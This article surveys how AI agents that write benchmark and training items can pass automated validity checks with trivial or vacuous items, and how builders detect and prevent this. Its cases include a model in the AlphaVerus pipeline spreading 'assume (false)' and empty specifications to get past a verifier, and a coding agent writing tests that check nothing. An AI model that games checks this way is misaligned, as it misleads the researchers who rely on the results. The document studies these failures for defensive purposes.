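# How AI agents that write test items pass automated checks with trivial items, and how to prevent and detect it

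## How an item-writing pipeline works and what it means to game it

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, each with a means of grading the answer, that researchers use to compare AI models. Each question or task is called an item, such as a maths question with its answer or a coding task with the tests that a correct program must pass. People wrote most older benchmarks by hand, but language models now write many of the new ones, often as agents that work in several steps, run code and revise their own drafts. Automated checks then filter the drafts to produce the finished set. The same kind of pipeline also supplies practice tasks for training models. Its main weakness is that the checks usually test whether an item is correct, so a very easy item can pass.

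### Why agents write benchmarks

The main motive is saturation, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines as the loss of reliable power to tell the best models apart. The paper compares the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models with the statistical noise in the scores on 60 text benchmarks. It finds 29 of them saturated, with saturation more common among the older ones. LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive-programming problems, is a clear example. Frontier models solve over 99% of its newest easy problems on the first attempt and over 90% on average across difficulty levels, according to *BenchEvolver* (2026), which presents a system for turning old coding problems into harder ones. The best scores on GAIA, a test of agents as general assistants, have also passed 90%, according to *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks* (Guo, Zhou and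 colleagues, 2025).

A benchmark can stop distinguishing between the best models while some of its tasks remain unsolved. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, compared the ten best agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. None of the 45 pairs differed significantly, although the ten agents together had solved only 91% of the tasks. They attribute much of this to pass/fail grading, which ignores how fast or how well a program did the job, and they recommend graded credit over a harder version of the same test. Graded credit requires tasks that yield a quantity, but only 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, compare a quantity with a threshold, and the samples they drew from three other benchmarks contained no such tasks. Because most items don't yield a quantity, benchmarks still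 seem to need a supply of new ones.

People write test items slowly. *A²utoLPBench* (2026) cites two earlier benchmarks of optimisation word problems whose makers assembled hundreds of problems each and labelled the answers by hand. Agent tasks take more work. According to *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), an author must write the instructions, configure the environment, work out the correct sequence of actions and confirm that the intended end state is reachable. Writing the evaluator can take more effort than writing the task. Dong and colleagues cite OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, whose makers spent twice as much effort per task on the evaluator as on the task itself. By contrast, Keren and colleagues generated and checked tasks automatically for about $2.50 each, and *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) reports producing 600 tasks in under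 ten hours.

### One item's way through the pipeline

*BENCHAGENTS* (Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2024), an early pipeline of this kind, used one agent to plan, a second to write items, a third to verify them and a fourth to grade answers. Later systems divide the work differently, but an invented coding item can show the parts most of them share.

The pipeline starts with a brief. Suppose the brief is for a hard programming problem that calls for dynamic programming, a technique that solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller, overlapping ones. The generator, the model or agent that writes items, drafts a problem that gives a grid of up to 12 by 12 squares, some blocked, and asks for the number of ways to cover the free squares with dominoes. It also writes a reference solution, the program whose outputs will serve as the correct answers.

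Next comes the validator, the automated check or set of checks that accepts or rejects the item. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCode*, use a check that suits this case. Their generator writes two programs for every problem, an efficient one and a slow one that works by brute force, and the pipeline accepts the problem only if both give the same output on every test. Human experts judged 94% of the problems that passed to be correct. (In *AutoCode* itself, and in other work on coding problems, "validator" is the name of a small program that checks whether test inputs respect the stated limits. The wider sense is the useful one for pipelines in general.)

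Suppose the efficient domino program mishandles a blocked square at the end of a row. The two programs then disagree on some small grid, and the validator rejects the draft. Pipelines differ in how they handle a rejected draft. Butt and colleagues drop any item that fails a check. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which generates tasks for testing agents against manipulative users, returns the errors to the writing model for correction, allows up to five attempts and then discards the task. The test-writing agent in *CodeContests+* (2025) also gets its rejected test cases back with comments. *BenchEvolver* returns both the reasons for past rejections and the kinds of mistake that models made on past items.

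After feedback about the bad grid, the generator can pass in two ways. It can correct the faulty program, or it can replace the problem with a simpler one on which a mistake is unlikely, such as counting the free squares in the grid. Any two competent programs will agree on that count. Keren and colleagues deliberately include a similar fallback in their pipeline. When the harder version of a task fails validation, the pipeline tries progressively simpler variants and, if those fail too, keeps the plain task it started from.

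Many pipelines also run a solver, a model or program that attempts the item. The solver can confirm that the item is solvable or measure how hard it is, and a pipeline may use it only to confirm solvability. If ten attempts at counting free squares all succeed, the item passes a solvability check but would fail a rule that requires some failed attempts. Items that pass every check join the accepted set, and the acceptance rate is the share of generated items that are accepted.

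### Validity and difficulty

An item is valid if it is well posed, solvable and correctly graded. For coding tasks, *BenchEvolver* treats validity as consistency, so the statement, the reference solution, the tests and the program that runs them must all define the same task. An item's difficulty depends on how solvers perform on it. It is usually measured by the solve rate, the share of attempts in which a given solver answers correctly, and a lower rate means a harder item.

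The two properties vary independently, as three items on the same grid show:

- Return the number of free squares.
- Return the number of ways to cover the free squares with dominoes.
- Return one way to cover the free squares with dominoes. (The grader compares the answer with a single stored covering.)

Counting the free squares is a valid item, because the statement is clear and the grading is correct, but it is trivial. A solver needs only a loop and no dynamic programming, so the item does not test the skill in the brief. Counting the coverings is valid and hard, once the program is right. An empty 12 by 12 grid has more than fifty quadrillion coverings, so a program that lists them one at a time would take too long. The standard solution sweeps across the grid and stores partial counts as it goes. Asking for one covering is invalid, because the grader marks every correct covering wrong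 except the one it has stored. Almost every solver will fail, which makes the item look even harder than counting the coverings, but the low solve rate has nothing to do with skill. Comparing two programs would probably expose this fault, unless both happened to search the grid in the same order.

Difficulty also depends on the solver. A frontier model may know the domino count from textbooks and get it right every time, while a small model fails. Noronha and colleagues ran two models eight times each on the same 280 generated office tasks, and classed a task as hard for a model when that model's average score fell below 0.30. They found that 39% of the tasks were hard for Claude Opus 4.6 and 70% for the weaker gpt-oss-120b.

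Their results include many cases of both kinds of mismatch. They took 300 tasks from an earlier automatic generator, Agent World Model, and kept the 217 that survived a manual review of graders and environments. The remaining tasks were largely sound but mostly easy. Claude Opus 4.6 found 90% of them easy, with an average score of at least 0.80, compared with 66.1% of a set that human experts had written for the same tools. Their own generator's output showed the opposite error, with much of the apparent difficulty coming from broken tasks. The share of tasks that looked hard fell from 57% before repair to 39% after three rounds of repair, which also removed the tasks that stayed defective.

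*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter sense of "valid", in which a task is valid only if an agent can solve it when it has the target skill and cannot solve it otherwise. Counting free squares does not meet this definition. The stricter sense describes well what a designer wants, but the narrower one is closer to what automated checks examine.

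### The gap that a generator can exploit

A designer wants items that are valid, hard and varied; Keren and colleagues state much the same three aims as validity, difficulty and coverage. A simple pipeline accepts any item that passes its checks. If the checks approximate validity alone, every valid item gets in, even if answering it takes no skill. In validator gaming, the generator exploits this gap between the designer's aims and the checks. It passes the checks in a way that defeats their purpose, in this case by writing trivial items.

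The acceptance rate is then an easily measured proxy for the usefulness that the designer cares about. In *BenchBench*, Zheng and Liu (2026) had several models design test suites and kept roughly 15,000 of 16,700 items, about 90%. A pipeline that wrote only free-square counts could match or beat that rate. To learn more about the items, they had a panel of models answer them. They also found that invalid items were associated with weaker discrimination between models (a correlation of about −0.62), which is a reason to keep validity checks and add to them.

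A gap in the checks does not always lead to trivial items. Butt and colleagues did not optimise for difficulty, and they warned that items written by a language model might be too easy for the language models later tested on them. Yet every model they tested had trouble satisfying all of an item's constraints at once.

A generator can game a validator without intending to, or even having any representation of the validator. Trivial items can also appear without any adaptation to the check. *Automating Benchmark Design* (2025) notes that many randomly sampled task settings will be either trivial or unsolvable. To show that a generator has adapted to a check, an experimenter would have to compare the items it writes with and without exposure to that check, or before and after training on the check's verdicts. The Agent World Model figures include no such comparison, so they show that a generator's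 items were easy but not whether acceptance contributed to this.

Few researchers use the term itself. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studies models that train on problems they write themselves. It discusses related failures as reward hacking and Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people or programs optimise for it. Some builders plan for the problem without naming it. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a pipeline for desktop-software tasks, the generator proposes tasks without conditioning on the available checks, so that the benchmark does not overfit to what is already easy to check. A later filter rejects trivial proposals.

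Validator gaming differs from the better-known case of a solver that cheats on a benchmark. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because some of those tasks are deliberately impossible and the grader counts doing nothing as the right outcome. That solver gets credit for work it hasn't done, and anyone who reads its transcript can see this. When the author of the test takes the shortcut, the solver's transcript shows no cheating. If the item asks for the number of free squares, for example, the transcript shows the solver counting them correctly. To detect the shortcut, a reviewer has to examine the item and ask what skill it requires.

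### What trivial items cost

An item that every model solves adds one point to every score. If 90 of a benchmark's 100 items are trivial and two models' solve rates on the other ten differ by 30 percentage points, their total scores differ by three points, which sampling noise can easily hide.

Filtering items with a validator can also inflate absolute scores, even when no generator is adapting to it. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) studied existing sets of sentence pairs in which a model should prefer the grammatical sentence. Among pairs whose labels human judges supported, the tested models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those a language-model validator flagged than on those it accepted. Removing everything the validator flagged raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of pairs at random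 left it unchanged. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but all of them looked closer to mastery than they were.

Trivial items lose their value more directly in training. A common reinforcement learning method has the model attempt each task several times and rewards each attempt according to how far it beats the group's average. If every attempt succeeds, none beats the average, and the task contributes nothing to the update. *BenchEvolver* offers some evidence from a small open model, gpt-oss-20b. Training on 880 older LiveCodeBench problems raised the model's solve rate on hard held-out problems from 40.0% to 45.1%. The model had already solved at least 404 of those 880 problems five times out of five. Training on 586 harder variants instead raised the solve rate to 47.6%. These results are from the best checkpoints from two runs of each kind, so the 2.5-point difference is suggestive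 at most.

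## Why a validity filter favours easy items

If hard drafts fail a validity check more often than easy ones, the items that pass will be easier on average than the drafts, even when the validator judges every item correctly. Hard drafts usually do fail more often, since a hard item gives its writer more chances to make a mistake. The generator doesn't have to learn anything for the set to become easier, so anyone who suspects it of gaming the validator should first work out how much of the easiness comes from filtering alone.

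### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a generator writes items of difficulty d with frequency p(d), and the validator accepts items of that difficulty with probability a(d). Out of N drafts, N × p(d) have difficulty d, and N × p(d) × a(d) of those pass. Dividing by the total number that pass gives the share of the accepted set that has difficulty d:

q(d) = p(d)a(d) / Σ p(k)a(k)

The sum runs over every difficulty k and equals the acceptance rate. If a(d) is the same at every difficulty, it cancels out and the accepted set has the same mix as the drafts. If a(d) falls as difficulty rises, the mix shifts towards easy items. With some invented rates, the shift looks like this:

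| Difficulty | Share of drafts | Acceptance probability | Share of accepted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 90% | 72.6% |
| Medium | 30% | 50% | 24.2% |
| Hard | 20% | 10% | 3.2% |

The filter passes 450 easy, 150 medium and 20 hard items out of 1,000 drafts. Hard items fall from 20% of the drafts to 3.2% of the accepted set, even though the overall acceptance rate of 62% looks reasonable.

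A more accurate validator would not necessarily fix this. Let v be the share of drafts at a given difficulty that are valid, t the chance that the validator accepts a valid item, and f the chance that it accepts an invalid one. The share of drafts accepted is then a = vt + (1 − v)f. A perfect validator has t = 1 and f = 0, so a = v, and the accepted set still favours items that the generator can write without mistakes. There is some evidence that v falls with difficulty. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) find in *CoDiQ* that when a model reasons for longer, it writes harder questions, but fewer of them are solvable. They also asked nine models to make a question harder up to eight times, stopping when a new version was unsolvable or easier than the last. No model averaged more than 4.2 rounds.

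Many pipelines test validity by having a solver attempt the item, so acceptance depends on difficulty. Suppose the pipeline accepts an item if at least one of K attempts matches the reference answer. A valid item that the solver gets right with probability s on each attempt then passes with probability 1 − (1 − s)^K. With four attempts, a valid item that the solver gets right half the time passes 94% of the time, while an equally valid item that it gets right one time in ten passes only 34% of the time.

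*SAGE* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule with four attempts. Its pipeline writes questions that an agent has to answer by searching Wikipedia, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as both generator and solver. The same model then sorted the failed items by cause. It attributed 74% of them to the solver, mostly because the search tool had not found the right documents, and the other 26% to a generator error or an ambiguous question. If that sorting is roughly right, most of the items that failed the correctness check may have been sound. A check that doesn't depend on the solver can keep such items. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), valid integration problems that the solver failed on every attempt made up 4.6% to 8.7% of the candidates, depending on the training round.

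### Filters that researchers have measured

In *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026) tested a filter on MATH, a set of problems that people have rated from 1 to 5 for complexity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the problems. The filter, a "double critic", then prompted the model to judge, in separate calls, whether each answer was correct and whether it was incorrect. The rejection rate rose with the human rating. Within each rating, the rejected samples also scored as more complex on the model's own scale. This is an example of a falling a(d), although people had written the problems and the model wrote only the answers.

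In the full pipeline the model writes both, and the critic rejected between 2% of items, for multiple-choice questions on cyber threats, and 61%, for law exam questions. Gemini itself scored only 57% on the law exam.

Losing hard items is not always harmful. Davidson and colleagues trained a smaller model on either the simplest 40% or the most complex 40% of the generated items. For grade-school maths, the complex items raised accuracy by 10% over the simple ones at 64,000 items. For the law questions, adding more items helped only when they were simple. Davidson and colleagues suspect the generator was too weak at law to teach the smaller model with complex examples. If so, the missing hard items would have been of little use.

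The clearest acceptance figures are for rare cases, which are not quite the same as hard ones. *CasualSynth* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) draws a set of facts from a causal model, such as an intensive-care patient's readings, and has a language model write them up as text. A verifier extracts the facts from the text and accepts it only if they all match the original set. On the first attempt, Llama-3.1-70B succeeded with 82% of typical sets and 18% of atypical ones, because it tended to replace an unusual combination with the usual one. By the selection formula, the odds of an atypical case among texts accepted on the first attempt are about a fifth of the odds before filtering.

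Their remedy is to keep the facts fixed, tell the model which of them it got wrong, and let it try again. After ten attempts the success rates were 99% and 88%, so the odds of an atypical case fell by only about 11%. The smaller Llama-3-8B still had a wide gap after ten attempts (89% against 58%). For test items, the equivalent would be to retry a failed hard item at the same difficulty. Keren and colleagues instead lower the difficulty by swapping a failed task for a simpler variant.

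### When the generator imitates the accepted set

The shift compounds if the generator uses the accepted items as examples of what to write. Suppose the generator in the example reproduces the accepted mix exactly, with 72.6% easy, 24.2% medium and 3.2% hard drafts, and the validator stays the same. The acceptance rate rises from 62% to 77.7%, and hard items fall to 0.4% of the new accepted set. Each further round of imitation multiplies the ratio of hard to easy items by another 10/90, or one ninth.

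The number of accepted hard items per 1,000 drafts falls from 20 to about three, but from the outside the change looks like progress because the acceptance rate rises. The rise equals the variance of a(d) divided by its mean, which here is 0.0976/0.62, or about 16 percentage points.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a curator picks one of several samples, favouring those with a higher reward, and the next generator trains only on the picks. When the curator has many samples to choose from, each round multiplies a sample's frequency by a quantity that grows with its reward, as in the selection formula. The expected reward rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the reward's variance. In the limit, the generator produces only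 the highest-reward kind of sample that it could produce at the start. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) finds the same limit. With acceptance as the reward, the generator in the example would end up writing only easy items, 90% of which pass. The proof assumes that each new generator fits its training data perfectly, so it is a better guide to the direction of the drift than to its speed.

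Ferbach and colleagues show that including some reference data in each round keeps the generator within a bounded distance of the original distribution. In the example, if half of what the generator imitates always came from the original 50/30/20 mix, the hard share of its drafts would settle at about 11% instead of vanishing. Hard items would still be only about 1.5% of the accepted set, because the filter hasn't changed.

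Imitation doesn't require changing the model's weights. AlphaVerus, a system that generates formally verified code, reuses accepted programs as examples in later prompts.

### Four routes to an easy item

An easy item in a finished set may have got there in any of four ways:

| Route | How the easy items arise | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The generator writes easy items before any check has run | Easy first drafts from a generator that knows nothing of the check |
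| Selection | The validator rejects hard drafts more often | Accepted items that are easier than the drafts as a whole, while the drafts themselves stay the same |
| Adaptation within a run | The generator simplifies its items after rejections | Redrafts that get easier after real verdicts, but not after as many retries with random verdicts |
| Training on acceptance | Training shifts the generator towards whatever passed | First drafts that get easier from one checkpoint to the next on the same briefs, but not in a copy trained on randomly chosen drafts |

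Only adaptation and training are learned gaming. A generator that writes easy items by default would keep writing them without the validator, and selection changes the set of items without changing the generator. Several routes can operate at once, and separating them takes a controlled experiment. However, a builder who saves every draft, including the rejected ones, can tell default from selection by comparing all the drafts with the accepted items.

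The distinction affects which remedy works. In *OpenComputer*, the generator proposes tasks without seeing the available checks, so it cannot tailor its first proposals to them. Selection can still occur later, when *OpenComputer* looks for gaps in the finished set and prioritises those that can be reliably verified. Features that are hard to check may therefore stay thinly covered.

The models that Peng and colleagues tested sometimes produced an easier question when the prompt asked for a harder one. Their pipeline stops at the first failure and sends no verdict back, so the models were not choosing easier questions in response to a rejection, although the result looks similar.

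### What generators write by default

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) compares generated items with human-written ones that followed the same guidelines. GPT-4-Turbo recreated parts of two reading-comprehension datasets based on Wikipedia passages. CondaQA tests what follows from a negated statement, and DROP requires counting, comparison or arithmetic over a text. Both datasets also include slightly edited versions of the passages or questions, and a model counts as consistent on a set of versions only if it answers all of them correctly.

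The three researchers revised their prompts over several rounds, checking 16 outputs for each promising version. In the final procedure for questions, the model wrote eight per passage and kept the first that passed a series of model-run filters. In the final samples of 100 or more, 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions were valid. Sixteen recruited language-processing researchers then compared generated and human items side by side, and judged the generated questions valid slightly more often than the human ones (64.5% against 58.1% for CondaQA, and 81.2% against 78.1% for DROP).

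To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues kept only generated items that one of them had judged valid and on which at least two of three human answerers agreed. They then tested five models on the generated and human-written versions. The table lists the human-written version first in each pair. The DROP score measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Solver | CondaQA accuracy | CondaQA full-bundle consistency | DROP score |
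|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 → 79.7 | 39.5 → 45.5 | 59.3 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 84.1 | 37.2 → 47.7 | 61.7 → 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 → 83.1 | 41.9 → 52.3 | 74.3 → 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 → 81.4 | 51.2 → 36.4 | 50.5 → 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 → 76.3 | 39.5 → 38.6 | 57.9 → 75.8 |

The generated questions were generally easier for the models, whose scores rose by 17 to 24 points on DROP and by 0.4 to 14 points on CondaQA. The main exception was Llama's consistency on CondaQA, which fell by almost 15 points and changed the ranking by moving Llama from first place to last.

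It is harder to tell how much of this is the generator's default. DROP's human question writers had to produce questions that an early reading model, BiDAF, could not answer, and GPT-4-Turbo did not have to meet that requirement. Part of the DROP gap may therefore come from a difficulty filter on the human-written questions. Gill and colleagues mention no such condition for CondaQA, where the gap is smaller. They also say that their own prompts and filters may have improved validity but reduced difficulty, which would be selection. Revising the prompts was a kind of selection too, since the researchers kept whichever prompt gave the most valid output. The generator also dates from April 2024, and a current model might do better.

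*SAGE* shows more clearly how a generator behaves by default, because Xu and colleagues report what theirs wrote before it received any feedback. They asked it for questions that would take between three and seven searches to answer. An item counted as hard enough if even the shortest correct attempt used at least the requested number of searches. The generator alone produced correct items 71% of the time, but only 18% of its items were both correct and hard enough. A filter for correctness alone would have passed a set in which three out of four items were too easy. The failures became more common as the requested number of searches went up.

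Asking for difficulty did very little to make the items harder. Without a difficulty target in the prompt, 84% of the items were correct and took 3.2 searches on average, while with a target, 71% were correct and took 3.3. The measure is strict, since one lucky attempt is enough to make an item count as easy, but it applied equally to both prompts.

The causes of the easy items don't suggest evasion. In 35% of them, the facts that the generator meant to scatter across several documents were all in one. In another 21%, a single query returned several documents at once. The generator had planned a long search and misjudged what the search tool would return. The remaining items were overly specific (31%) or only superficially complex (13%).

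Xu and colleagues then changed the pipeline to redraw any item that failed on either correctness or difficulty, up to three times. The share of items that met both requirements rose from 18% to 47%. Showing the generator a record of the solver's searches before each new attempt raised it to 50%, with a larger advantage at the higher targets. Most of the gain therefore came from testing for difficulty and trying again.

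### Acceptance as a proxy

Learned gaming is an instance of Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) traces the law to Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control, and notes that Strathern later extended it to measures in general. In machine learning, the resulting failure is usually called reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the reward its designers wrote down but does badly at what they wanted.

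*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise. It calls two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if moving from one policy to another can raise the first reward while lowering the second. In the paper's example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the instructions reward only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic (worth one point) to cleaning the other two rooms (worth two). Similarly, validity is only one of the qualities that matter in a test item.

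The worked example meets that definition. A generator's policy is the mix of items it writes. Moving from the original mix to the imitated one raises acceptance from 62% to 77.7% but lowers the number of accepted hard items from 20 per 1,000 drafts to about three.

Adjusting the acceptance score is unlikely to remove the problem. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, including those that choose at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. For example, if a generator can mix items in any proportion, its average acceptance and average usefulness are both weighted sums over the same mix. Unless the two sets of weights differ only by a scale factor and a constant, some change in the mix will usually raise one sum and lower the other.

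*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less demanding standard. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true goal under some base policy. Optimising the proxy counts as hacking only if it leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. Acceptance fails this test too. If the goal is valid hard items and the validator makes no mistakes, acceptance and usefulness have a correlation of about 0.11 across the original drafts, because an invalid draft is never useful. But the mix that maximises acceptance is all easy items, so it yields no valid hard ones.

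A given generator will not necessarily game its validator. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from a guarantee of hacking, and how hard the system optimises matters a good deal. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes an "extremal" kind of Goodhart failure, in which a proxy works up to a point and then does harm. In one of its examples, which is close to the present case, a coding agent told to maximise test coverage writes tests that run every line, check nothing and always pass.

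Early on, a rising acceptance rate may be a good sign. If the generator in the example learned to write hard items more carefully, so that 30% of them passed instead of 10%, acceptance would rise to 66% and the hard share of the accepted set would rise to 9.1%. But acceptance also rose in the imitation case, where the hard share collapsed, so the acceptance rate alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

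The underlying mistake is to treat a constraint as an objective. A designer wants as many useful items as possible, provided each one is valid, but a pipeline that maximises acceptance selects only for validity. Skalse and colleagues list constrained reinforcement learning, which separates the objective from the constraint, among the alternatives to maximising a single reward.

For an item-writing pipeline, a simple version is to set a quota for each level of difficulty and tolerate whatever acceptance rate results. At the rates in the example, filling a set with 100 easy, 100 medium and 100 hard items would take about 1,310 drafts, of which about 1,000 would be attempts at hard ones. The acceptance rate would be 23%, which looks much worse than the original 62%. The calculation assumes that the generator can write to a requested difficulty. The *SAGE* results suggest it often can't, so the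 builder would have to measure the difficulty of each accepted item before counting it towards a quota.

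## Writing validity checks that an empty item cannot pass

In formal verification, a verifier proves that a piece of code meets a written specification on every possible input, including inputs that a set of test cases might miss. But the verifier can't judge the specification itself, and if the specification requires nothing, the proof succeeds for any code. An item built on such a specification is empty, meaning a solver can pass without attempting the task. An empty item is invalid because its grading is wrong, but it will pass any check that assumes the grading is correct.

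### Specifications that any program satisfies

A specification has two parts. The precondition restricts the inputs that the program has to handle, and the postcondition restricts the outputs that it may return for them. For an input x and an output y, the specification allows the pair whenever this statement is true:

Pre(x) ⇒ Post(x, y)

The arrow means "if the first part holds, so does the second". The whole statement is true whenever the first part is false or the second part is true. A specification therefore allows every output if no input meets its precondition or if its postcondition always holds.

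Suppose a generator writes an item that asks for a program to sort a list of numbers, and the grader passes any program that the verifier can prove correct against the item's specification. Four programs would fare as follows under five specifications:

| Specification | Return the input unchanged | Return an empty list | Return as many zeros as there were numbers | Sort the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
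| The output has the same length as the input | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The output is in ascending order | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The output contains the same numbers as the input | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| The output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Any postcondition, with "false" as the precondition | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

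In a sorting item, a postcondition that requires only an output of the right length accepts a program that returns its input unchanged. One that requires only ascending order accepts a program that always returns an empty list. The item tests sorting only if the output must be in ascending order and contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. If the precondition is "false", the specification covers no inputs, so even a perfect postcondition has no effect.

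*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification sound for a program if it allows everything the program does, and complete if it allows nothing else. A verifier establishes only soundness. All five specifications in the table are sound for a working sorting program, but only the fourth is complete.

### How empty specifications spread

Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) give an early account of this problem in an automatic pipeline in *AlphaVerus*. They used Llama-3.1-70B to translate 562 programs from Dafny, an established verification language, into Verus, a newer tool for verifying Rust programs. The model drafted many translations of each program, each with a specification and proof, and a search procedure repaired drafts that the verifier rejected. Accepted translations became examples in the prompts for the next round.

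A draft could pass the verifier trivially if its specification was too weak or if its code contained the statement "assume (false)", which developers use while debugging a proof. This statement makes the verifier assume a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so any program then passes.

To see what their filters were preventing, Aggarwal and colleagues removed them and ran the pipeline on 100 of the programs. At first a single translation used "assume (false)". Before long the model was using it in all of them, and the number of correct translations levelled off while the number of accepted ones kept growing. Blocking that statement led to other shortcuts, including trivial specifications and a rarer debugging option that permits infinite loops. (A program that never returns can't return a wrong answer.)

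The shortcut spread from one program to all of them, as it would if the model imitated accepted translations, starting from one lucky draft. This also counts as learned gaming, because the shortcut spread through the examples in the prompts. A control run with randomly chosen translations as examples would have made the experiment stricter, but the model's default habits would hardly explain such an increase.

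The full pipeline uses three filters:

- **Rules.** A string search rejects any program that contains "assume (false)", an attribute that exempts code from verification, or a trivial precondition.
- **A comparison model.** A language model reads the original program and the translation, and judges whether their specifications and algorithms match. It does this several times, and the pipeline discards the translation if enough of the judgements are negative.
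- **An exploit model.** A language model sees the specification and tries to satisfy it with the simplest program it can, such as one that returns an empty array. It gets 32 attempts. If one of them passes the verifier, the pipeline discards the translation.

The rules are easy to run but cover only tricks that someone has already noticed. The comparison model needs a trustworthy original, so it can check translations but not newly invented items. The exploit model is probably the most useful of the three for someone writing new items, because it needs neither a list of tricks nor an original. It also improves with use, since its successful exploits become examples for later attempts. It may discard some sound items whose correct solution is very short, but a benchmark builder would often want to remove those anyway.

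The finished collection held 247 translated programs, including some trivial ones that the filters had missed. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EXVERUS*, wanted to test a proof-repair system on tasks from this source, but found that many had tautological preconditions or postconditions, which made the programs trivial to verify. They asked a language model whether each task had this fault, repeated the question five times with slightly different wording, and took the majority vote. Removing the flagged tasks left 67, or about 27% if they started from all 247 programs, which seems likely.

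Removing the empty specifications fixed the grading but did not make the remaining proofs difficult. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 64 of the 67 cleaned tasks (95.5%) with each of the three repair methods that Yang and colleagues compared, so its results could not show which method was best.

### Why a vacuous specification can win

Training can favour empty specifications even when its designers never intended to reward them. Huang and colleagues train models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs, with a reward that builds up in stages:

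| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| The output contains readable Dafny code | 0.05 |
| The code compiles | 0.15 |
| The verifier proves that the program meets the specification | 0.30 |
| The specification rejects known wrong outputs | up to 0.50, in proportion to the share rejected |

A specification whose only postcondition is "true" compiles and verifies, so it earns 0.50 even though it rejects no wrong outputs. A detailed specification that compiles but that the verifier can't prove earns 0.20, even if it is one clause away from being right.

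The training method again compares each attempt with the average of its group, here eight attempts, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If seven serious attempts fail verification and one vacuous attempt passes, the average is 0.2375. The vacuous attempt scores about +2.65 and each serious one about −0.38, so the update pushes the model towards writing "true". Groups like this would probably be common early in training. Before reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote a verifiable specification in only 1.7% of attempts on the main test set, although the programs in that set are longer than most.

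To prevent this, Huang and colleagues give zero reward to vacuous annotations, such as a postcondition of "true" or a precondition of "false", and to any attempt that contains an "assume" statement or alters the program. In the group above, the vacuous attempt would then score −2.65 and the serious ones +0.38. They present this rule as a precaution and ran no training without it, so the size of the problem it prevents is unknown.

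A rule that looks for particular wordings can miss empty postconditions that are worded differently. For example, "the result is at least zero or less than zero" is as empty as "true", but would still score 0.50 if the rule missed it. A stricter design could withhold the 0.30 for verification until the specification rejects at least one wrong output.

Those wrong outputs are the more general defence. To make them, the pipeline runs the program on a range of inputs, records what it returns, and has a language model propose plausible but incorrect values. For example, one program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the wrong outputs are 14 (the sum), 100 and 3, and for the empty list the wrong output is 99. A specification might cover only non-empty lists and require the result to be at least as large as every element. It would reject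 only the 3 and score 1/4. If it also required the result to be in the list, it would reject 14 and 100 as well and score 3/4. To reject the 99 and get full marks, it would have to cover the empty list too.

Building 58,256 of these tests for 5,002 programs cost about $250, or five cents a program. The tests also exposed weak specifications in existing datasets. For example, one program searches a list for an item with a given name and reports whether it found one. The dataset's postcondition requires a match to exist whenever the program reports one, but it places no restriction on a report of "not found", so a program that always reports "not found" satisfies it. The postcondition rejected only two of the eight wrong outputs.

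Removing the wrong-output stage from the reward lowered the share of wrong outputs that the 1.5-billion-parameter model's specifications rejected from 22.2% to 19.1%. Removing the verification stage instead raised the share to 29.4%, but fewer specifications could be proved than before reinforcement learning began. Rewarding a model for rejecting wrong outputs, without testing that its specifications still allow the right ones, produces strict but useless specifications.

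When used for test items, this method can mark valid answers as wrong. Huang and colleagues define a wrong output as one that the given program would not return, which works for a task with one right answer per input. But if an item asks for any way to cover a grid with dominoes, most outputs that differ from the program's will be wrong, and some will be other valid coverings. A pipeline that treated these valid coverings as errors would push the grader towards accepting only the stored answer.

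### Solvers that find the weak specification

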